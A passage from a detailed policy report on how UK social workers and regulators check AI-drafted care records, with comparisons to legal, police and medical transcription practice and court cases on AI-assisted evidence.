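In the United States, a Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review the AI-created records according to the state medical board's standards for medical records. These standards give reviewers a definite target, but they describe what a good record contains, so the law has the same weakness as Social Work England's standards. In Canada, Ontario approved AI scribes without setting a pass mark for accuracy and relied on doctors to find the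 errors.

### What regulators are working on

Several bodies have promised more, including the Department for Education. In Scotland, SSSC's *Safe use of artificial intelligence (AI)* describes guidance and training materials in development, along with a survey of how workers use the tools. McLaughlin and colleagues are preparing a full policy framework for Scottish health and social care, and planned a further meeting with the sector for autumn 2026. They are working on the framework with staff representatives, which could help if it covers how much time workers need.

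The Professional Standards Authority oversees Social Work England and the main regulators of health professionals. On 17 September 2026 it issued a joint statement with 38 regulators and registers, which PSA (2026) describes as a commitment to develop shared principles for the "safe, ethical and effective use of AI". Shared principles would help in a hospital where nurses, doctors and social workers use the same scribe. However, the statement commits the regulators only to principles, and the UK already has many of these. The authority also doesn't oversee SSSC or Social Care Wales, so a social worker who moved from England to Scotland would leave its remit.

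Other reforms concern products. On 6 October 2026 the government said it would take forward all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. The government has promised new legislation and closer monitoring of AI medical devices after they go on sale. The monitoring could reveal which products make the most errors. But it might not cover the software that most needs it, because a scribe that only transcribes and summarises may no longer count as a medical device.

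Practical rules on checking are probably most likely to come from a programme that the Department of Health and Social Care funds at the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises on care practice. The institute holds quarterly meetings where councils can raise problems with AI, and it passes those problems on to the department. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) describes the first meeting, which 54 people attended on 5 August, and interviews with four technology suppliers and two sector organisations.

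The people Lacey heard from supported having a human in the loop but asked what "meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in busy practice environments". They wanted practical guidance on reviewing AI outputs, and asked how much auditing was enough and how a record should show that AI helped to draft it but the practitioner made the final judgement. Lacey presents this as early intelligence, not formal research, and people who attend a meeting about AI problems are more likely than others to have had them. But councils were asking these questions three months before the national guidance came out, and the questions are a good test of it.

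The Department for Education has also collected evidence, through a call on AI in children's social care that closed on 1 May 2026. It said it would publish the results and its response that summer. Social Work England commissioned two pieces of research on AI in 2025. Its *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a roundtable it held with social work regulators from the other UK nations, senior social workers, academics and people with experience of using services. Consultation on this scale should make a future standard easier to accept, but it takes time, and workers are already approving drafts every day.

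### The case for principles

Regulators have good reasons for avoiding detailed rules. The Professional Standards Authority calls its approach "right-touch regulation", which means using no more regulatory force than a risk requires. The UK government has taken a similar approach to AI in general. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the UK has no AI-specific law, and that existing regulators apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) under the laws they already enforce.

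A fixed checking time, such as 20 minutes per draft, would be far too long for a note of a phone call and too short for a child protection assessment. A worker could also meet the requirement by spending 20 minutes and missing every error, even though a colleague who found and fixed them all in 18 minutes would have broken it.

Rules about what workers must check a draft against can also fail. If Social Work England required workers to check every draft against the audio, a worker who dictated notes in the car would have to replay their own dictation for no good reason. Councils might also keep recordings of people's most private conversations for longer, in case someone needed to show compliance.

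These objections are convincing against a fixed number of minutes or one procedure for every document, but less so against telling workers that they can't identify a transcript's mistakes from the transcript alone, or that a summary of a safeguarding visit needs a closer check than a supervision note. Under the Scottish interim guidance, higher-risk uses already need greater scrutiny, and listing the documents involved would be a small addition.

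Principles also work best when the people applying them have learned what they mean in practice. Social workers know roughly what an accurate record looks like because they have read hundreds and supervisors have sent some of theirs back. They have no similar way to learn what an adequate check looks like, because colleagues check silently at their desks and the resulting record looks the same whether the check was good or bad.

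### Why nobody has written the details

The rules stop short of a standard partly because no organisation controls everything a standard would need. Social Work England can set rules for social workers but can't reduce their caseloads. Councils can, but each one writes procedures only for its own staff. The MHRA regulates products only if they are medical devices. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the data protection principle that personal data must be accurate, which applies to every record however a worker produced it. Its guidance on AI is under review because of a 2025 change in the law.

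Care inspectors could help enforce a standard. According to the second version of NHS England's scribe guidance, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of care services, may look at whether an organisation has deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report incidents. An organisation could meet all three criteria even if its staff spent only two minutes checking each draft.

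Most care workers in England also don't have to register with a professional regulator. The "member of care staff" who must review an AI care plan may therefore answer only to an employer, so new standards from Social Work England would not apply to them.

Trowler said in November that "no single profession, organisation or part of government can answer these questions alone". That is true, but it also makes it easy for each organisation to wait for the others. Lacey found that some councils were deliberately moving slowly while they waited for the market and national guidance to mature. Eichler (2026) reported for the website LocalGov that the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for oversight.

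Weak evidence also makes it hard to set a standard. No published study in social care appears to have compared short checks with long ones, so a regulator that chose a method today would largely be guessing. Contributors to Lacey's report said time savings were much easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing, fairness or long-term outcomes. They wanted both transcripts and summaries monitored for accuracy, critical omissions, bias and respectful language. The Ada Lovelace Institute has recommended a What Works Centre for AI in public services, which would gather and test this kind of evidence.

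Waiting for better evidence before setting a standard makes that evidence harder to collect. If one council's workers check against memory and another's against the transcript, and neither council records which, a researcher who finds fewer errors in the first council can't tell whether the method, the software or the caseload made the difference. A provisional rule would at least give researchers something to test. Councils at the August meeting asked for national guidance to come earlier, "even where the position remains provisional".

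The speed of change has also discouraged people from writing detailed rules. The project behind the Research in Practice report produced no specific resources on AI in children's social care "because technology is moving so quickly". NHS England's experience supports this caution. It published three versions of its guidance on adopting scribes between April 2025 and July 2026, and the official view of whether summarising software is a medical device changed during that period.

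But the rules on checking have been more stable than the rules on products. When NHS England edited its page for professionals in May 2026, it left the instruction to check every output as it had been in March. This is to be expected, because a new model may make fewer errors or different ones, but a worker still has to compare the draft with some evidence of what happened. Rules about particular software features will go out of date quickly, while advice that a transcript and its summary can share the same mistake should last as long as software writes summaries from transcripts.

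The British Association of Social Workers published practice guidance in 2025, while the technology was still changing. Its head of policy and research, Luke Geoghegan, said there was "no uniform or standard approach" and that councils were at very different stages, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. He also said social workers would come across AI even if their employers had not introduced it. Banning the tools may lead to hidden use that no checking rule will reach.

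Money may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A council that bought a tool to save time has little reason to adopt a rule that uses up some of that time. If a council had 300 regular users, as Dumfries and Galloway did, and they recorded as often as staff in Kent's pilot, reading every transcript once would take them about 140 hours a week in total, or almost four full-time posts. A council that required this would have to report smaller savings than a neighbour that didn't, even if its records were better.

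Central government faces the same temptation. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the November guidance under a headline about cutting paperwork, and used Swindon's time savings to promote it. Some of Lacey's contributors worried that pressure for savings could rush adoption before anyone had properly considered its ethical, legal and practical consequences.

Yet the lack of rules can also cost councils money. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that the absence of a framework worried social workers and employers and often held them back from using AI at all. A standard that takes half an hour of each worker's week might allow a cautious council to start using AI and save more time than the standard takes.

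## Who answers when an error gets through?

Suppose the 82-year-old man's record lists him as independent on the stairs, so the council gives him no help with them, and he falls. The speech recogniser transcribed "can't" as "can", and the language model turned the mistake into a fluent sentence. The vendor sold a tool that didn't mark the word as doubtful. The council let the audio expire, a manager booked the worker for four other visits that day, and the worker approved the draft. Several people and companies could have made the error less likely, but only the worker's name is on the record.

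The social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed accepted full responsibility for what their tools produced. But CYP Now describes a survey of staff in the NHS, social care and other services in which nearly half of respondents were unsure who was accountable for the generative AI outputs they used at work. The interviewees mostly used a tool their council had bought, whereas the survey covered generative AI in general, which may explain some of the difference.

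### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | What it leaves to others | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model transcribes or summarises | Checking the output | The vendor, through a contract |
| Tool vendor | Prompts, treatment of unclear audio, default deletion dates | Turning the draft into a record | The council, through a contract, and the data protection regulator on security |
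| Employer | Choice of tool, training, caseloads, how long to keep the audio | The accuracy of each record | Courts, inspectors, the ombudsman and the data protection regulator |
| Manager | Targets, allocation of cases, supervision | Checking each draft | The employer, and the professional regulator if the manager is registered |
| Practitioner | Notes, edits and approval | Nothing | The employer, the professional regulator and the courts |

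OpenAI, which supplies the language model in Newcastle's version of Magic Notes, tells users in its standard terms to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Beam says Magic Notes produces a first draft for the social worker to finish. Both positions are reasonable up to a point, because neither company was at the visit.

But a vendor can make a first draft easy or hard to check. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE says that some transcription tools fill the gaps left by silence or poor audio, and so have "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice", according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. Others delete the audio within 30 days as standard. A worker would have a much better chance of correcting the draft if the tool marked these gaps and kept the recording longer.

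A council could demand such features when it buys a tool. If it accepts the standard settings, the vendor decides how long the evidence is kept. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default* describes a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory in which Natalie Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default.

English law generally makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, so someone harmed by a careless record would normally sue the council, not the worker. The claim could still fail, because the Supreme Court has limited when councils owe a duty of care in providing social services.

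Managers can affect the record too, and the professional regulator sometimes looks at what they did. In a redacted decision published by Social Work England (2026), a social worker alleged that a line manager had pressed them to write up informal conversations as formal supervision records. The case examiners thought it important to ask the former employer or manager to respond to the allegation. They might do the same if a worker blamed a poor check on a manager's targets, though the regulator could not lower the targets.

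Using AI without permission shifts more of the risk to the worker. The British Association of Social Workers warned in its practice guidance that liability increases when someone uses AI on a personal device without the employer's agreement, Community Care reports. The association's Luke Geoghegan told Social Care Today (2025) that informal use isn't always forbidden, because some employers have never addressed it. Their workers could break no rule and still have no employer's procedure to rely on.

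### Disciplinary cases

The British Association of Social Workers has said that social workers have been disciplined for not checking AI notes, but this claim is poorly documented. When the association's Professional Social Work Magazine covered the Ada Lovelace Institute's study in February 2026, it warned of "professional or legal repercussions" but described no cases. Employers usually discipline staff in private, so cases could easily exist without a public record. Without a published decision, though, outsiders cannot tell what the workers missed or how much time they were given to check.

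There is no well-known fitness-to-practise decision about an AI-drafted care record either. *Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct*, a survey of professional sanctions by the regulatory lawyer Baggs (2026), takes all its actual cases from law. For healthcare, it describes only what might happen, such as a local investigation or a referral to the regulator.

An older case without AI shows how a panel might approach false text in a record. Local Government Lawyer's *Social worker suspended for 12 months for copying and pasting* describes a man with 25 years' service at one council who copied eight assessments from forms about other people. The assessments were for the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the legal checks that apply when a care home or hospital confines someone who lacks the capacity to consent. Copying a form is a choice, whereas a worker who misses an AI error may have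 been trying to get the record right. But a panel might see little difference if the worker repeatedly approved drafts without reading them.

The legal profession has gone further. In 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who had used AI to write a defence against disciplinary charges and cited cases that were wrong or irrelevant. When the regulator pointed out the errors, Kumar used AI to write the explanation, which contained more errors. Kumar claimed to lack the expertise to verify the output and to be used to working under supervision, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyer used fake AI cases to defend himself at disciplinary tribunal* (2026). The tribunal rejected this argument. Kumar also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal would have imposed the same penalty for the AI failures alone. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach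 The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* adds that the tribunal did not need to know whether AI had produced the false material, because the lawyer had the same duty not to mislead in either case.

A social worker who said "I didn't know how to check it" would probably fare no better than Kumar. But Kumar could have looked up every case in a law library, and anyone still can. If a social worker's tool deletes the audio after 30 days, nobody can check the record against it a few months later.

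### *Cornwall Council v M and F*

The fullest public account of a social worker answering for AI-generated text comes from the Family Court case *Cornwall Council v M and F* (EWFC 306), which Judge Flexman heard in Truro in September 2026. The council wanted care orders for three children. The court had found in April that the parents had subjected the two older ones and another sibling to extensive physical abuse. The mother had gone back to her country of origin, and the father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives there to raise the children.

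An independent social worker, acting as an expert witness, wrote five parenting and kinship assessments, including updates. Such reports cause delay and expense, and courts usually give them considerable weight compared with the views of the council's own social workers, according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026).

The first assessment did not mention AI. In answer to later questions, the expert said Microsoft Copilot had helped organise information and draft the text, but had not analysed anything or reached any conclusions. The expert said they had reviewed, amended and verified all the content, and took full responsibility for it.

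Two later reports contained Copilot's remarks about its own drafting. One described the new version as about half the length of the old one and "more likely to withstand cross-examination", and another praised the wording as balanced and analytical. Anyone who had read those pages with moderate care would have deleted both remarks. The expert then testified that AI had generated one entire report from their notes, but maintained that the opinions were their own.

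The judge described a sliding scale of AI use, from acceptable to unacceptable, and accepted that it can be hard to say where help with presentation ends and AI authorship begins. Transcribing conversations and correcting grammar raised no significant issue. Generating an entire report was a higher-risk use, even though the source material was the expert's own. The software had produced the analysis, subheadings, layout and structure. The reports did not sound like the person giving evidence, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes the judge's concern about that difference.

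The judge also relied on the rules for expert reports in family cases, which require experts to say who carried out any test, examination or interview. Those rules were not written with AI in mind, but the judge thought some uses of AI could resemble involving a third person. The leftover commentary showed that human oversight had been inadequate.

The court did not place significant weight on the expert's evidence, partly because of the use of AI and partly because the judge found that the written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. The reports had other faults, and it was unclear whether these faults came from Copilot or from the original notes.

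The expert's statement that they had verified everything closely resembles the line NHS England suggests adding to AI-assisted letters. In this case, the text contradicted it. If the expert had deleted two passages, the court would have had much less evidence of a poor check, although the reports would have been no more reliable.

The judge's view of transcription also leaves a problem for social workers. The reason given for accepting Copilot was that it is a closed, secure tool with no risk of publication. That addresses confidentiality, but a secure tool can still transcribe "can't" as "can". Lefley worries about this stage because a court will struggle to establish what somebody said if the original audio no longer exists. A social worker may also have to give evidence about a meeting months later, with only an AI account that they never checked at the time.

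*Cornwall* does not settle how a court would treat a council social worker's AI-drafted assessment. The case concerned an expert witness, who has special duties, and the decision is from the Family Court, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect its approach to apply more widely. But a tool that drafts a whole assessment from a recording does something similar to what the expert asked Copilot to do. Before filing such an assessment, a council lawyer would be wise to ask how much of the analysis came from the social worker.

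### The Victorian ChatGPT investigation

The expert in *Cornwall* worked independently, so no employer shared the criticism. In an earlier Australian case, the employer was criticised. In September 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court.

The parents in the case faced charges over sexual offences that did not involve the child. The worker's notes recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The report instead mentioned the doll as a sign that the parents were providing age-appropriate toys, presenting evidence of risk as a strength. The worker had also entered sensitive details about the family into a public version of ChatGPT. The regulator concluded that the errors had not changed the outcome for the child.

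The regulator found that the department employing the worker had breached the state's privacy principles on accuracy and security. The department's general technology policies were not enough, because it had given staff little guidance on generative AI. Almost 900 of its employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. A review of the worker's wider unit found about 100 cases with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff.

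Councils now mostly buy secure tools, which deals with the confidentiality breach. The error about the doll could still happen, because every fact in the sentence might be correct while its meaning is wrong.

### How a person can correct the record

UK data protection law also puts the main duty on the employer. A council is normally the "controller" of its care records, meaning it decides why and how to use the personal data in them, while a vendor such as Beam processes the data on its behalf. The controller must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it has. So if a worker approves a false statement, the Information Commissioner's Office can examine the council's actions, in addition to any questions the professional regulator may have for the worker.

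The man who fell could first ask for a copy of his record. The council would normally have a month to reply, and could withhold material likely to cause serious harm. He could then ask it to correct (or "rectify") the entry about the stairs. The council would again have a month, or up to three if the request was complex. If it agreed, it would have to tell any organisation it had sent the entry to about the correction, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

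The law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which covers the error about the stairs. People can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding the man's omitted remark about baths. Opinions are harder to change. If the record says that his daughter seems overwhelmed and she disagrees, the council may keep the statement, marked as an opinion, and add a note of her objection. A summary that merely plays down a woman's needs, like some of those in Rickman's study, might contain no incorrect fact for her to challenge.

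If the man complained on day 100 and the council took three months to investigate, Newcastle's 120-day limit for keeping recordings would pass before the investigation ended. He could ask the council to keep the recording, but only if he knew that it existed and might soon be deleted. Once it was deleted, he would have only his own account to challenge the written record.

If the council refuses, he can complain to it and then to the Information Commissioner's Office, or ask a court to order the correction. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can look at whether a faulty assessment led to too little care. All of these routes except court are free, but they require persistence from people who may be ill or frightened of losing support. CASCAIDr (2026) argues that the language of AI-created records can affect people's ability to understand and challenge what is written about them.

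People also need to know that a tool was involved. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require councils to list their transcription tools in the public register that Newcastle used. That would help a lawyer or advocate more than the man himself, who is unlikely to search a government register after a fall.

### Does signing a record mean owning its errors?

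Traditionally, the social worker who signs a record answers for its errors. By signing, the worker tells later readers that they can rely on the record, and those readers can't investigate how each sentence was written. The worker was also at the visit, unlike anyone at Beam or OpenAI. If workers could blame the software, they would have less reason to read the draft. The Civil Justice Council takes a similar view of lawyers, whose responsibility for a document does not pass to the technology provider, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*.

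Social Work England recorded a debate at the regulators' roundtable on AI about whether prescriptive guidance might conflict with holding social workers accountable. The concern is reasonable if workers would follow a checklist and stop thinking. But a rule requiring them to check names and medicines against the audio would also make it easier to hold them accountable for not doing so.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, made the best-known argument on the other side in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot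 disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

According to Eichler, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that social workers may carry disproportionate risk for errors in AI-generated content. The researchers also warned that employers and policymakers were leaving social workers to "navigate these challenges on their own".

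The comparison with pilots is limited because Flight 447's crew had only minutes to act, while a social worker can reread a draft, ring the family or refuse to approve it. If Copilot's remarks about cross-examination remain in a finished court report, only the social worker can reasonably be blamed. Elish's argument is much stronger when the tool mishears a word, the transcript repeats the error and the audio is no longer available. Even a careful worker can then have no way of finding the mistake, because the vendor and the council decided between them what evidence would be kept.

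Workload falls in the middle. A worker with ten drafts and half an hour to check them could refuse to approve any more, and the traditional view implies that they should. This would mean telling a manager that someone's care must wait while the worker checks the software's drafts. An experienced social worker might do it, but a newly qualified one probably wouldn't.

### Proving an adequate check

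Both sides of this dispute need a definition of an adequate check. Without one, people tend to treat the error itself as evidence that the worker was careless, although even the trained annotators who checked dictated hospital notes missed some errors.

On the earlier illustrative figures, a social worker who approves ten drafts a week for 46 weeks approves 460 a year. If 5% contain a consequential error and the worker catches 60% of them, about nine get through. A colleague who caught 90% would still let through about two. Either could face an investigation, depending partly on whether their errors happened to harm somebody.

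Suppose the better checker is under investigation. They might say that they spent 25 minutes on the draft, searched the transcript for medicines and compared the rest with their notes. The council's procedure requires a "thorough" review, but no rule defines what counts as thorough. The edit history shows only a few changed words. If the notes have been put in the confidential waste and the recording has expired, the worker can't show that they did any of these checks, and a colleague who skimmed the draft for two minutes could give the same account.

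The council, as the employer, might say that it trained its staff and told them to check everything. But if it never decided whether they should read the transcripts, which could take a busy worker almost three hours a week, it would have had no reason to allow for that time in caseloads. It could produce the policy and the training register, but it couldn't show that the worker had time to do the checks the policy required.

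## How do other professions define an adequate check?

Social workers are among several groups of professionals who sign text they did not write. Lawyers have long relied on research by trainees, and hospital doctors on notes prepared by a typist or scribe. Police officers in several US states now sign reports that software drafted from their body camera recordings. These professions differ greatly in what they can compare the text with, which largely determines how much of their practice would work for a care record.

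### Legal research

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the leading English judgment on lawyers who use AI. In a written argument for a dispute about emergency housing, a barrister cited cases that did not exist and claimed that the law "requires" a council to house a homeless person who has asked for a review. Under the statute, the council "may" do so but does not have to.

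The court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check its accuracy against authoritative sources before relying on it. These include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. Unlike the judgment, the UK care rules mostly don't specify what to check AI output against.

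To check a citation, a lawyer confirms that the case is in the database and reads whether it supports the point. Unlike a social worker who has spent 12 minutes on a draft, a barrister who has done this for all 12 citations in an argument knows that the check is finished. The judge and the opposing lawyers can look up the same cases, so a barrister who skips the check is quite likely to be caught.

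The court can make the lawyer pay the other side's wasted costs, refer the lawyer to their regulator or, if they knew the material was false, treat their conduct as contempt. It said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. In choosing a penalty, it considers whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and said that in future cases it would ask whether they had. A council might similarly be asked how much checking time it had allowed for in its workers' caseloads.

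The system is good at exposing false citations, but it has not stopped lawyers from filing them. Regulators had been publishing warnings since 2023, and the court remarked in its judgment that there was no shortage of guidance. Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI-assisted citations lawyers check.

One tribunal has since asked for more proof. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* describes *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), in which the taxpayer's written argument contained inaccurate AI case summaries. For the next hearing, the tribunal required the full judgment in every case cited, direct quotations and a signed statement that someone had checked each reference, summary and statement of fact. A social worker could similarly attach the relevant transcript passage to each important statement, though that would not reveal a misheard word.

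### Lawyers, witnesses and experts

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The Council made 15 recommendations, with different rules for lawyers, witnesses and experts.

Under the Civil Justice Council's final report, lawyers would not have to declare that they used AI to draft their arguments. In its *Interim Report and Consultation* (2026), the Council considered a declaration unnecessary if a named professional takes responsibility for the document. It also reasoned that AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, that disputes about which uses counted could cause delays, and that naming the tool might suggest that some of the responsibility had moved to it. The final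 report leaves guidance to the professional regulators, who can give more detail and update it more easily than the courts can, as Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) notes. A new practice direction, a set of instructions from the courts, would bring together the existing case law on verification and penalties.

Social work already makes a named professional responsible for checking the record, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found in interviews that this alone does not produce consistent checking. Naming a professional works better for a legal argument, because an opponent will attack the argument using the same statutes and cases. A record of a home visit is more like a witness statement, because it is one person's account of something few others saw.

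The Civil Justice Council is much stricter about witness statements. A witness would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. Influence includes affecting what the witness selects or how they develop it, even if the software writes none of the words. The aim is to make sure that witnesses give evidence "in their own words", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

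Almost no AI-drafted care record could meet that test, because summarising means choosing what to include. Lewis Silkin worry that the test is too broad even for the courts, since it might catch a lawyer who uses AI to put a witness's raw evidence into chronological order. Still, the reasoning behind it applies to social care. Society for Computers & Law give the example of an employee whose AI assistant turns rough notes into a polished account and strengthens the causal language. Checking the final text for obvious errors would not show whether the software had changed the substance. The same could happen in social care if a draft joined the 82-year-old man's sore hip and his fall with "because" and the worker found nothing odd.

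Experts could use AI, but would have to declare any use that generated or influenced the substance of their report and describe the method in enough detail for the other side to test it. The expert in the *Cornwall* case gave the court a general assurance instead.

The interim report also found that lawyers may use software to transcribe a witness's words, but no general rule obliges them to verify the transcript, a gap social workers will recognise. It warned that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or audio of the interview. Under an existing rule for trials in the business courts, a statement drafted by a lawyer should not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness told them. A social worker could check each sentence of an AI-drafted care record in the same way to find anything the AI had added, but this would not reveal omissions.

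Courts have begun to draw conclusions when the original draft of an AI-edited statement is missing. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* describes *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), in which two witnesses had used ChatGPT to tidy their statements. Both said they had written the first drafts themselves, but neither provided those drafts to the court, and the judge gave their evidence less weight.

The recommendations are not yet in force. The committee that writes the civil court rules has to consider them first, and Gowling WLG think some changes could come in April. The recommendations would cover only civil proceedings, so they would not apply to a social worker's statement in a family court care case.

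### Police reports

Draft One does for police officers much of what Magic Notes does for social workers. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, released it in April 2024. The software turns a camera's audio into a draft narrative, which the officer edits and signs.

California's *Penal Code section 13663*, passed in 2025, requires more proof than any of the UK care rules when police use AI to write reports. The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with an audit trail showing who used the software and which recordings it drew on. Supporters wanted a way to test the official version of events. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of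 the state's public defenders' association argues that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

The first draft is useful because anyone can compare it with the signed report. A change from "50 mg" to "15 mg", for example, shows that somebody noticed an error. Without the first draft, an outsider can't tell the software's errors from the officer's. EFF, a US digital rights group, criticised Draft One for keeping no record of which parts came from the AI and which from the officer. California's law does not require officers to compare the draft with the footage, so an officer could sign from memory. The law also requires agencies to identify the footage but does not itself require them to keep it.

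Two Arizona decisions from late 2026 show that disclosing AI use may do little on its own to make a report reliable as evidence. In one case, a state trooper's report stated that AI had helped write it and that all the facts came from the officer's account, but the original account was not attached. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, could not tell which statements were the officer's, found no probable cause and released a man suspected of drunk driving. In the other case, an officer in Gilbert had declared that they had reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits. Fenzel still gave the report limited weight because it included so little information about how much the AI had contributed. The line that NHS England suggests adding to letters gives no more information than the Gilbert officer's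 declaration.

Evidence on the quality of the reports conflicts. Weaver told a CELCIS webinar that AI had made police reports more accurate, but in a study reported in Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), 92 senior officers rated AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The difference was enough to move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The officers could not reliably tell which reports AI had helped to write, so prejudice against the technology is unlikely to explain the lower ratings. However, they rated only how accurate the reports seemed, and comparing the reports with the footage would be a better test.

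Comparing a draft with the footage can be decisive. In *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (2026), Fradella and White describe an Australian trial of Draft One on a past case. The draft said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer reviewing the footage caught the mistake, which would have looked entirely believable to someone reading only the draft.

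### Planted errors

Axon has also tried to make sure officers read their drafts. One optional setting inserts deliberate errors for the officer to find and delete, and another requires a minimum amount of editing. An Axon representative told Police Magazine that the company wanted "enough friction points" for officers to take each step seriously. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, in which the planted error was a claim that a suspect had a convincing alibi "involving a time loop".

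An error like that will reveal when an officer never opened the draft. But anyone who skims the text for two minutes should spot it, so deleting it is weak evidence that the officer would notice an invented threat or a missing "not". The editing requirement is even weaker. Officers in Warren must write 10% of each narrative, which they could do by adding 60 words to the end of a 600-word report without reading the rest.

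More believable planted errors would make a better test but also a more dangerous one. If a social worker missed a planted "takes 50 mg", the software would have to remove it before the draft reached the care record. If it didn't, the safety check itself could harm someone. Practice drafts about invented people would avoid this risk, but workers may read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

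A manager would also need more than a few planted errors to judge a worker fairly. With five planted errors, a worker who catches 60% of errors has about an 8% chance of finding them all, while a worker who catches 90% has a 59% chance. A perfect score is therefore encouraging, but the better worker would still miss at least one error about 40% of the time.

It is unclear whether planted errors keep officers alert, because many departments have not used them. For *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025), Mother Jones obtained records from seven US departments, six of which had turned off the features that made officers review their drafts. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required officers to make a few changes but let them bypass the requirement. Seven is a small sample, and the settings may have changed since. But a council under pressure to save time would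 have the same reason to turn off anything that slowed its staff.

There is still a strong case for some kind of test, because reviewers tend to become less attentive after a run of good drafts. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, gives the same warning about officers in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* If a department left planted errors switched on, they could reveal this drop in attention before a real error did.

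### Scoring medical transcription

Medical transcriptionists, who type up what doctors dictate, have the most developed method of scoring accuracy. Two US bodies, the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity and the American Health Information Management Association, have published joint guidance on assessing transcription quality. A reviewer listens to the dictation, compares it with the typed document and sorts the errors by severity. Critical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, could harm the patient. Other errors change the meaning less dangerously or only make the document untidy.

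Each class of error has a weight, and the trade commonly expects a score of at least 98%. One method of calculating it is

score = 100 − (error points ÷ number of lines × 100).

Suppose a critical error counts as 3 error points and a minor one as 0.5. A 100-line document with one wrong dose and two punctuation errors has 4 error points, so it scores 96 and fails. A 250-line document with the same three errors scores 98.4 and passes.

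The patient would get the wrong dose either way. A scheme of this kind therefore needs a separate rule that any critical error fails a document of any length. This matters for care records because an assessment can run to many pages, while a critical error, such as wrongly recording someone as "independent on the stairs", can take up one line.

Reviewers normally score only a sample of each transcriptionist's work and check beginners more closely. Sampling gives them time to listen to the audio, which would take too long for every document. But serious errors are rare enough that a small sample can miss them. In the earlier illustration, 20 of every 1,000 approved records still contained a consequential error. At that rate, a council that compared 50 records with their recordings would have a 36% chance of finding no such errors. It would need to check about 150 records for a 95% chance of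 finding at least one. At 28 minutes per recording, the average in Kent's pilot, the listening alone would take 70 hours.

Zhou and colleagues showed that professional transcriptionists can remove most of the serious errors in dictated notes, but did not test whether scoring transcriptionists' work makes them more accurate.

The method also works better for transcripts than for summaries. A doctor who dictates a note has already decided what belongs in it, so any missing sentence is an error. A summary of an hour's home visit has to leave things out, so reviewers would first have to agree on which omissions mattered, and social workers might well disagree about whether to include a remark such as "I get fed up on my own".

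Transcriptionists learn to leave a blank when they can't make out a word and to flag it for the doctor, a habit that would need no scoring. The blank shows the reader exactly where to check, unlike the guess that some AI tools put in its place.

### Human scribes

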